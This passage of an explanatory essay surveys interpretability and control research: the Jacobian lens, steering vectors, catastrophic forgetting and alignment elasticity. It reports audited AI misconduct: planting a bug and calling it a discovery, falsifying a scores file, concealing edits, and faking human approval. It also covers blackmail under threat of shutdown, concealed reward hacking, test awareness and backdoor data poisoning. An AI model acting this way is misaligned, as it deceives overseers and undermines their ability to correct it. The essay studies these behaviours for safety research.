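3. To read new activations, h, they multiply h by J and apply the model's own final step. This gives a score for every word, and they look at the top few.

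In symbols,

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of two words and represents each token with two numbers. Its final step uses the first number as the score for "tennis" and the second as the score for "basketball". In a middle layer, the numbers are 3 and 1. An older method, the logit lens, applies the final step directly to these numbers and gives "tennis". But if the later layers on average swap the two numbers, J × h is 1 and 3, and the Jacobian lens gives "basketball", with a probability of about 88% if we ignore the rescaling.

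A concept can affect the output in ways specific to one context, so averaging over many texts is important. The average reflects roughly what the activations make the model likely to say, now or later, if the subject comes up.

The lens takes little compute to make. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he notes that averaging over 10 texts works almost as well as averaging over 1,000. His team made a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four texts and eight high-end Nvidia chips, though they didn't check its quality thoroughly. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder learned from 40 billion tokens. The lens also needs no separate labelling, because each of its directions comes with a word attached.

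### Do the words affect the answers?

The words that the lens lists might only reflect decisions that the network makes elsewhere. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word's direction for another's and left the rest of the activations unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

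They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The method did not get worse from the smallest model to the largest. This is encouraging about scale, although three models from one company are limited evidence.

In a wider test, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in sentences with different questions about them. The swap gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Either the model computes with small numbers in some other way, or it represents them in directions that the lens doesn't find.

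Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that a few lens directions can combine to form. To test whether the J-space has a special role, they found the direction for each unstated concept by a different method and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of cases, and this fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

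With the ten strongest lens directions removed at every token, Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge sentiment and find facts in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero under the strongest version of the intervention, and it became worse at summarising and translating than an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

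### What the lens leaves unread

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations, so by that measure the lens leaves at least 90% of the model's activity unread. In the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the cause is the model or a defect in the lens. In the last few layers, it mainly shows the next word. Even in the layers between, some readings make no sense to anyone. The lens also lists concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how they relate.

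The J-space may matter more than its ten percent share of the variation suggests. If forming a deceptive plan takes the sort of flexible reasoning that fails without the J-space, the J-space is the right place to look for one. But the lens could miss behaviour that doesn't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model tracked the length of its lines to break them in the right places, but line length appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked a question that depended on it.

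Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a model with enough practice at some kind of misbehaviour might likewise carry it out without the concept entering the J-space. In its summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic adds that it doesn't know what mechanism determines which concepts enter the J-space.

Global workspace theory, an account of the human brain, inspired these experiments, including the tests that separate flexible from automatic processing. According to the theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously in parallel, and a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a small shared space that all the processes can read. Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global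 Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it gives researchers a concrete mechanism on which to test the theory. They find it most interesting that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it.

Dehaene and Naccache also list what the model lacks compared with the human brain. In the brain, signals loop back through the same circuits, while a transformer makes a single pass for each token. Claude has no body, and its weights do not change as a result of a conversation, so it has no lasting memory of events. They thought at first that the J-space held too much, with around 25 active directions compared with three or four items in human working memory. Anthropic then found that when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache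 had also asked whether concepts enter the J-space all at once, as they enter awareness in people. Anthropic fed the model blends of two country names, and from about 38% of the way through the network the activations settled sharply on one country or the other.

Two of the commentators' doubts bear on oversight. Dehaene and Naccache recall earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. They suspect the J-space is similarly limited and contains the model's account of some of its processing rather than the processing itself. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study AI consciousness, point out in the same collection that a language model has no clear division into modules that all receive what is in the workspace. Many circuits may run without interacting with the workspace.

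### What turned up in the audits

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to transcripts from the audit of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic carried out before releasing it. In each of these cases the model did something dishonest or broke a rule:

- It failed to find a bug in a codebase, so it decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model's own text contained any word about deception.
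- Asked to improve a system's performance, it edited the file of scores instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values, and "realistic" while it was deciding to make the edit.
- It replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and did not disclose this. The lens showed "hiding" and then "secret".
- It had a second AI agent approve its action and passed the approval off as a human's. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud" as it wrote the message, and "unsafe" as it acted.

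So the model represented these acts as deceptive or unsafe while carrying them out. An auditor who read the full transcripts could probably have spotted all four acts without the lens. The lens helps more in explaining why they happened, since finding "fake" at the moment of the edit makes an honest mistake less likely.

In an audit of Opus 4.5, the lens pointed to another explanation for behavior that looked like an attempt to cover up bad news. The model had asked to look up recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" over the search results, so the model had apparently taken them for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate it. Nanda says he would not have thought of this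 explanation on first reading.

The lens also picks up objections that the model doesn't state. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then made its answer begin with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, much more than it did before post-training, the stage that teaches the model to act as an assistant. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected.

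### Can reading show whether training worked?

A model may behave the same during training whether training has removed a hidden aim or left it intact. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the lens could be used to detect the difference, using models that others at their company had deliberately made misaligned. One was trained on synthetic documents about cheating on coding tasks, then with reinforcement learning, during which it often cheated. Later safety training made it behave well in chat, but not when working as an agent on coding tasks.

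The researchers gave successive versions of this model 40 ordinary coding requests that offered no reason to cheat, and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the lens output at the start of each response. A clean model showed almost none. The signal was substantial after training on the documents alone and grew with reinforcement learning. Safety training only partly reduced it, which fits the misbehaviour that remained. The signal was absent on requests unrelated to coding.

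Another model had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", while the logit lens showed neither.

The conditions were favourable because the researchers knew what was hidden and so which words to count. Nanda also warns that deliberately misaligning a model may make it think about the planted subject all the time, which a naturally misaligned model might not do. He was unimpressed by the first result, because he suspects this kind of broad misalignment is easy to detect, but very impressed by the second.

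Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to study a new training method. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through 10,000 tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied principles Anthropic had written for its models, not on its behaviour in the tasks. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had fabricated a bug. Training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (open admission) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). When the researchers removed the lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The same removal had no effect on the original model. In a second test, with a hidden order to deceive in the instructions, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions for the corresponding words reversed only part of the improvement.

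### What happens when a model stops recognising a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. In a scenario Anthropic has used for some time, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair will shut it down that day. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 did not. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice, and "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

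Gurnee and colleagues ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. They repeated the runs after removing the lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "simulation" and "testing".

| | Unmodified | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model said it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Even with the directions removed, the model declined to blackmail in 167 of the 180 runs, usually saying that blackmail is wrong. Evaluation awareness was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, but probably not the main one. Still, ordinary testing would have recorded a blackmail rate of zero, making the model look safer than it was.

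Nanda doubts that the experiment isolates the model's unspoken belief that it is being tested. Removing the directions makes the model less likely to write words like "fake", and what it writes affects what it does next, so the intervention might have worked just by censoring its written reasoning. He still expects an effect beyond that, because the unmodified model also never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at the 7% rate seen after the intervention, about four of those runs should have ended in blackmail, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 2%. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but they came from only six prompts, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

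The alarming words poorly predicted what the model would do. By the end of the prompt the lens showed "threatening", "assassination" and "murder", but the unmodified model never attempted blackmail. The concept of blackmail would probably also be active in a model that notices the opportunity and declines it. A monitor that flagged such words would have raised a false alarm here.

### Who checks the readings?

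Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and to miss important things, so he recommends using it to suggest explanations and testing them with other methods. But those methods have similar problems. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens and activation verbalizers tended to agree when measuring evaluation awareness. Nanda gives this agreement limited weight, because both methods rely on how the model represents words. When the researchers tested an automated auditing agent, it did about as well with the lens as with verbalizers in some settings and much worse in others, such as detecting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). But the answers that counted as correct in the case studies came partly from verbalizers, and Nanda isn't confident that they were right.

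One way around this is to test on cases where the answer is already known. In a comment on an online forum, Pranav Viswanath reports that he injected chosen concepts into a model's activations and that a verbalizer named them, with no false positives in four kinds of control. He has not yet tried this on naturally arising cases, such as evaluation awareness, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

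Anthropic also has an interest in the results. It built the lens, chose the scenarios and interpreted the readings of its own models. Language models graded the honesty tests, and Haiku 4.5 wrote the reflections that it then learned from. A grader from the same family as the model it grades may miss the same errors and accept excuses it would produce itself. Claude Opus 4.8 also helped with the first draft of the invited commentary, as Dehaene acknowledges.

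The best outside check is Nanda's attempt to replicate the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open-weight model from a different developer. He considers the core claims replicated. Swapping words had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the multilingual results held up. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which he thinks may be because his team made mistakes or because the model is weaker. On questions with an unstated step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those swaps did not provide evidence of step-by-step reasoning. The J-space may become clearer as models improve, which would be good news for reading their internals. Parts of the account may also be specific to Claude.

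The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. This objection matters less for auditing, because researchers can swap a word and see whether the answer changes. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* (2026), Hoel also found no clear division into early, workspace and late layers in open-weight models, and argued that the logit lens already captures much of the structure. Gurnee and colleagues concede the point about the logit lens, but the lens missed the hidden objective that their method found.

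Google DeepMind may soon test the lens on a different family of frontier models, its own Gemini. Nanda says the lens is worth trying on Gemini and that he wants to use it in audits. He predicts it will be moderately useful, but would not be surprised if it failed to help in a given investigation.

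## Does editing activations still change behaviour in larger models?

When Anthropic's researchers swapped one concept for another inside Claude, the answer changed to match more often on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Those edits were meant to show which concepts the model uses. To control a model by editing it, a developer needs edits that reliably produce the wanted behaviour and leave other behaviour alone. The edits should also work better than a sentence of instructions, which takes almost no effort to write and needs no access to the internals. Most of the evidence on these points comes from activation steering in open-weight models.

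### How to build a steering vector

Most steering studies follow roughly the recipe in the earlier example of polite and rude text. The steering vector, v, is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text at one layer. While the model writes, researchers replace that layer's activations, h, with h + αv at every token, where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) also ran the model with α set to zero as a control. It steered a layer halfway through the network, so the remaining layers could process the change.

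Suppose a toy model has two activations per token and uses them in its final step as the scores for "Sorry" and "Sure". The activations average (3, 1) when the model refuses a request and (1, 2) when it complies, so the difference v is (2, −1). A dangerous request produces the activations (1, 2), and the model begins its answer with "Sorry" 27% of the time. Adding αv with α at 0.5 changes the activations to (2, 1.5) and raises that figure to 62%, and setting α to 1 raises it to 88%. A real model has many layers between the edited one and the output, and they may amplify, cancel or otherwise change the effect of the edit.

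### Two studies of size that disagree

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built their vectors from multiple-choice questions, such as a request for help stealing money with one answer that refuses and one that offers tips. Then they steered one layer at a time, tried every layer, and recorded how much the model's answers shifted. The best layer was about 40% of the way through the network. The peak effect, y, fell with size, and they fitted a curve to it:

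y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters. The paper gives no unit, but it must be billions, because with the raw count the exponential term would vanish for all three models and the curve would be flat. With x in billions, the fitted effect is about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion.

The curve has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to three models. It can pass exactly through almost any three points that fall and then level off, so a good fit is no evidence that the shape is right. Taken literally, it predicts that a trillion-parameter model would be as easy to steer as the 70-billion-parameter one, because the exponential term is already negligible at 70 billion. The data can't confirm that or rule out a further fall. They show a large drop between the two smaller models and hardly any over the next fivefold increase in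 size.

Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in a larger model outweighs the steering vector. They didn't test this, and they tried only one steering strength, so a higher one might restore the effect. They found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at every model size. They think this is because RLHF had already moved the models close to maximum refusal. If so, editing may be better at removing a safeguard than at strengthening one.

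Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested five Pythia models and got a different answer. He used 23 pairs of contrasting concepts, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, and measured how much steering raised the probability of the target word.

| Size of model (parameters) | Concepts rated steerable, out of 23 | Average rise in the target word's probability |
|---|---|---|
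| 160 million | 5 | 0.011 |
| 410 million | 6 | 0.038 |
| 1 billion | 7 | 0.022 |
| 2.8 billion | 9 | 0.030 |
| 6.9 billion | 9 | 0.037 |

Billa reports that the average effect of steering grew about 3.4 times from the smallest model to the largest. But the 410-million-parameter model did as well as the one 17 times its size, so most of the growth comes from the smallest model's very weak result. The count of steerable concepts is steadier, but it doesn't measure steering. It includes any concept for which the logit lens, applied to some layer, picked out the right word on more than 10% of prompts. This accuracy was a good predictor of whether steering works, with a rank correlation of 0.86 in the two largest models. The correlation and the count both levelled off above 2.8 billion parameters.

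The two studies can both be right. Billa's largest model is about as big as the smallest Llama, so their size ranges barely overlap. One study steered refusal, which developers deliberately train into chat models, while the other steered a link between Paris and Europe, which models learn from ordinary text prediction. Ali and colleagues measured shifts between two fixed answers, one of which the models already favoured, and Billa measured the probability of a single word. We can therefore infer very little about how model size affects steering in general from a rise on one measure and a fall on the other.

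Billa's results also show that a study can easily miss an effect by steering at the wrong layer, even one where a probe can read the concept. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a probe could identify a concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering in the early layers did nothing. When he tried to turn "London" into "Paris", steering at the middle layer, the usual choice, had no effect, but steering at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in Paris.

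Larger models may also recover from steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while still being steered. Smaller models did this less often. Switching off 26 features cut the rate of repeated attempts by a quarter. The behaviour could protect a model against someone tampering with its activations, but it could equally undo a correction by its developers, because the model can't tell the two apart. It is a small obstacle for now because it happens so rarely.

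### Does steering beat asking?

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 19 steering methods with two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The task was to make the model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 2. The paper also measured eleven kinds of damage, including less fluent writing, worse maths, more social bias and weaker resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), and averaged them.

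On both models, any steering method that had a stronger effect than the better kind of prompting also did more damage. The table gives some of the results for the smaller model. The first three columns of figures use the 0-to-2 scale, and the last shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
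|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR, a trained steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference of averages, as in the recipe above | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Prompting wasn't better in every respect. A-PSR had a stronger effect than any prompt, and a developer can adjust the strength of steering, which is hard to do with words. The comparison also depends on how much each side effect counts. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures, and prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them. When they drew weights that mostly fell on a few measures, prompting was unbeaten in 89% of cases for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore do better with steering. The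 methods that edit a single layer also all used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger. Billa's results suggest that this choice could matter a lot.

Steering does worst when the request is specific. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set targets at three levels of detail in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* A broad target might be to express autonomy, and its most detailed version is to use the word "self-authored". On Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, difference-of-averages steering scored 2.76 out of 4 on broad targets and 0.07 on the most detailed ones, while prompting scored around 3 at all three levels.

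How well steering works also depends on the type of behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scoring each out of 100. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation (71.3 against 69.4), but much lower on imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak think steering can amplify a tendency the model already has but can't supply the facts needed to sound like Marie Curie. Steered answers were also less relevant, averaging 44 compared with about 80 for prompted ones.

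### Side effects

Steering one behaviour usually changes many others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured this for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered one behaviour at a time at several strengths, generating about 128,000 answers per model, and a separate language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours. In each model, 15 to 20 of the behaviours didn't respond reliably to their own steering vector.

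Among the rest, steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. A typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, while a random direction moved it by about 0.007. In the Gemma 3 family, the average number of side effects rose from about 22 at 4 billion parameters to about 32 at 12 billion. Steering may cause more side effects in larger models, but this comparison covers only two models, and the range over which each behaviour could be steered differed between them.

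Steering towards one elaborate style of answer tends to bring out others and suppress short answers, which accounts for most of the side effects. But some effects are asymmetric. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A common safety check, which measures how similar a steering vector's direction is to the refusal direction, can't predict such effects because the similarity of A to B equals the similarity of B to A. In these models, a low similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that the model would still refuse after steering.

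Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast side effects without steering the model. They trained a probe for each behaviour at a later layer and used ordinary text to fit a table of numbers that translates activations at the steered layer into activations at the later one. Multiplying the steering vector by this table estimates its effect at the later layer, and the probes estimate which behaviours that effect will raise or lower. For the side effects it ranked as largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, against 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. That would help a developer decide what to test, but it would not justify skipping tests. The scores are also less reliable than the close agreement between two language models suggests, because blind human ratings reproduced the ordering on only four of fifteen headline behaviours.

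### What is left if prompting does as well?

White-box editing seems to add little if a developer only wants a politer or more talkative model. Anyone with black-box access can write a prompt, which will usually do less harm. This barely affects Belrose's argument, which rests on gradient-based training, and the fine-tuned model in the comparison did fairly well. It does weaken the entry for direct intervention in Pope's table, because researchers can change a model's internals however they like but don't yet get the behaviour they want.

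But prompting works only if the model follows the instruction, and people worry about alignment because a future model might not. Steering doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Telling a suspicious model that it isn't in a test may just make it more suspicious, whereas Anthropic's researchers suppressed the concepts of testing and fakery directly. The comparisons with prompting include no case like this. They mostly measure how well a model adopts a style or topic when it has no reason to resist, so they don't show whether steering would work better on a model that does resist, where it is most needed.

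Editing may therefore be more useful for running experiments than for controlling a deployed model. Even in experiments, it's not always clear what an edit has done. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used steering vectors much larger than the natural changes in the models' activations. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task worked, and four other vectors of the same size did little or nothing. In a Qwen model, three of the other vectors worked at least as well as the intended one. A researcher who had tried only the intended vector on Qwen might have concluded that it isolated the right concept. An experiment that suppresses one concept needs controls like these, and some check on the two or three dozen other behaviours that may have changed.

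### How far these models are from the frontier

The studies that compared steering with prompting used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the study of side effects used models of up to 12 billion. The largest models in the steering studies have 70 billion. Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but the open-weight Qwen model for which Nanda's team made a Jacobian lens has 397 billion parameters, almost six times as many as the largest Llama and 44 times as many as the larger Gemma 2. Extrapolating that far would be risky even if the studies of the effect of model size agreed.

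There is reason to expect larger models to be easier to steer without damaging their other abilities. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding to them, largely preserved its models' benchmark scores. It attributes some of the remaining damage to interference between features, which it suggests affects smaller models more. There is also direct evidence that editing works in frontier models. Besides the concept swaps in Claude, Billa cites the study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence its behaviour. Both results come from Claude's developer. Outsiders could run similar tests on the largest open-weight models, but according to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), the open-source steering libraries don't yet support models that are split across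 many processors, as the largest ones usually are.

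## Do larger models resist changes to what training put in?

Belrose's case for optimism depends on shaping models, not steering them, and developers shape a model in stages. They pretrain it on a huge amount of text, post-train it to be helpful and safe, and often fine-tune it again. Each stage after the first has to change some of what earlier stages put in, and this might get harder or easier as models grow.

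Whether resistance to change is good or bad depends on what the model learned first. Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model to refuse to help build weapons. If the refusals resist change, anyone who downloads the model will need a lot of data and compute to train them away. But if the model has also picked up a habit of faking test results, the same resistance makes that habit harder to correct. The developer would like the model to resist only other people's training, but gradient descent works the same way whoever runs it.

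Resistance could mean that a change takes a lot of data, takes many training steps, or is shallow, so the old behaviour can easily return. A model might learn a new behaviour from a few hundred examples and lose it after training on a few dozen others. Depth is also hard to define. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) edited the weights of five models to make them refuse less or answer more briefly, fine-tuned them on data that pushed mildly the other way, and tested separately whether the new behaviour and the weight edit survived. It reports that the old behaviour came back although the edit was still there.

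### Forgetting

Neural networks that learn one task and then another often lose much of their ability at the first, a problem known since the late 1980s as catastrophic forgetting. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, tested whether larger models forget less. They pretrained eight image-recognition models on about 14 million images. Each model then learned to tell apart aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and after that dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. After learning the second group, a transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first group, while one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than 0.5%.

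Ramasesh and colleagues found that the best combination of old-task and new-task accuracy a model could reach improved with size. The larger models therefore did not keep the old task by failing to learn the new one, so a model can resist forgetting without resisting training.

Larger pretrained models may forget less because they represent different things with less overlap. Suppose a model's last layer scores an image by multiplying its activations by a set of weights. A training step on a dog picture moves the weights in the direction of that picture's activations. If a cat picture has activations (1, 0) and the dog picture has (0, 1), the step doesn't change the cat's score. If the dog picture has (0.8, 0.6), the cat's score moves 80% as much as the dog's. On a measure where zero means no overlap, one network averaged 0.907 when trained from scratch and 0.466 when pretrained. Among pretrained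 models, overlap fell as size rose. Without pretraining, size made no clear difference to forgetting.

The evidence on language models was preliminary. Models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters trained on film reviews for 1,500 steps and then on Wikipedia for 10,000, and the larger ones again did better on the two combined. The models also forgot much more of their original pretraining than of the tasks they learned afterwards. Fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers cut the largest transformer's accuracy on its pretraining images from 48% to 30%, and the smallest transformer's from 27% to under 1%. A model of an older design with 62.6 million parameters also fell to under 1%, from 45%, so size alone did not prevent the forgetting.

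Later results are also mixed. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that networks with more units per layer forget less, but *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which longer training removed the benefit of size. Its own results suggest that the effect of size depends on how much a network learns new features during training. Longer pretraining reduced forgetting in the image models of Ramasesh and colleagues, but *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that too much pretraining makes language models of several sizes less adaptable. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that it can also make their fine-tuning less stable, so that a tiny disturbance leads to a different final network. Developers usually pretrain larger models on more text, so comparisons between finished models can't easily separate the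 effect of size from that of pretraining.

These experiments mostly measure skills. Alignment is more about which skills a model uses, and when.

### The pull back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pretraining, a property they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. The better a model predicts a dataset, the shorter the code needed to store that dataset, so compression measures how well the model has learned the data. They argue that a model favours the largest dataset it was trained on, and pretraining data outweigh alignment data by orders of magnitude.

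Suppose a toy model only chooses whether to comply with a request or refuse it. Complying is the right answer in 80% of 10,000 pretraining examples and 10% of 100 alignment examples. A model trained on all of them together fits them best by complying at the average rate, 8,010 / 10,100, or about 79.3%. Adding 10 examples where complying is right raises the best rate by about 0.02 percentage points, to 8,020 / 10,110.

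The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The average loss on the alignment examples rises by about 0.00086, while the loss on the pretraining examples falls by about 0.0000085. The first change is about 100 times as large as the second, which matches the ratio of the two datasets' sizes. Before the extra examples were added, the model had settled where the two datasets pulled equally hard in opposite directions. For 100 alignment examples to balance 10,000 pretraining examples, each has to pull 100 times as hard, so a small shift changes its loss 100 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

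Their theorem makes a similar claim about whole distributions of text:

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the large and the small dataset, k is the ratio of their sizes, and l is the size of a third dataset divided by the size of the small one. The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The theorem assumes that:

- the model learns from all three datasets together;
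- text consists of only two symbols, and the model captures it perfectly up to some length, which is greater for larger models;
- the datasets are independent, and the probabilities of the possible texts in each follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution;
- the small dataset is far smaller than the large one, and the third is far smaller still.

The hardest assumption to accept is that the model learns from everything together. The toy model still complies 79% of the time, so the alignment examples hardly affected it. Real developers do alignment training after pretraining, and the resulting model refuses much more often than a model at the balance point would. The theorem describes a model at that balance point, so it doesn't show that an aligned model will return to it.

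The theorem also seems to have a sign error. Ji and colleagues conclude that adding the third dataset changes the compression of the other two in the same direction. But at a balance point, a small shift that worsens one has to improve the other, as in the example. Their proof avoids this result only because an approximation drops a term as large as the answer. Correcting the error keeps the factor of k but makes the two changes go in opposite directions. Model size does not appear in the conclusion either way, and Ji and colleagues leave to future work how elasticity depends on the number of parameters.

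Their experiments are more useful. In one, they saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots on later ones' answers and later snapshots on earlier ones' answers. Training a later snapshot on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss in every case, though sometimes by almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721). The gap between the two directions was smaller for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion in five of the nine comparisons and larger in the other four, so this test doesn't suggest that resistance grows with size.

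A second experiment does suggest that larger models resist such changes. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples lost the good behaviour faster at first. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost it faster at first and then more slowly. The pattern was similar when the researchers trained models to write negative film reviews and then positive ones. Larger models therefore also abandoned the unwanted style more readily, which is encouraging for correcting unwanted behaviour. A 72-billion-parameter model showed the effect too, but a single run at that size can't show whether the effect was stronger.

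A fast fall could mean that the model is reverting to its pretrained behaviour, or that larger models learn faster from any further training. One way to tell would be to fine-tune the models towards something far from both their pretraining and their alignment training. If larger models also moved faster in that direction, elasticity would not be needed to explain the result.

### Learning new behaviour from little data

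There is some evidence that larger models need no more data than smaller ones to learn a new behaviour, and sometimes less. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, and 100 were too few. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

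This is worrying for security, because an attacker doesn't need to plant more documents as models grow, but encouraging for developers, because a small amount of the right data still affects a larger model. But gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn, and the comparison across sizes measured how the behaviour appeared, not how long it lasted. Souly and colleagues studied persistence only at 6.9 billion parameters, where a different planted behaviour (switching from English to German) faded slowly as the model trained on clean text.

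*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) fine-tuned six models on 400 examples each to resist persuasion. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 responded much more strongly than the 7-billion version. Size alone didn't ensure a strong response, though, since a written instruction worked better than fine-tuning on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

### Planted behaviours that survive safety training

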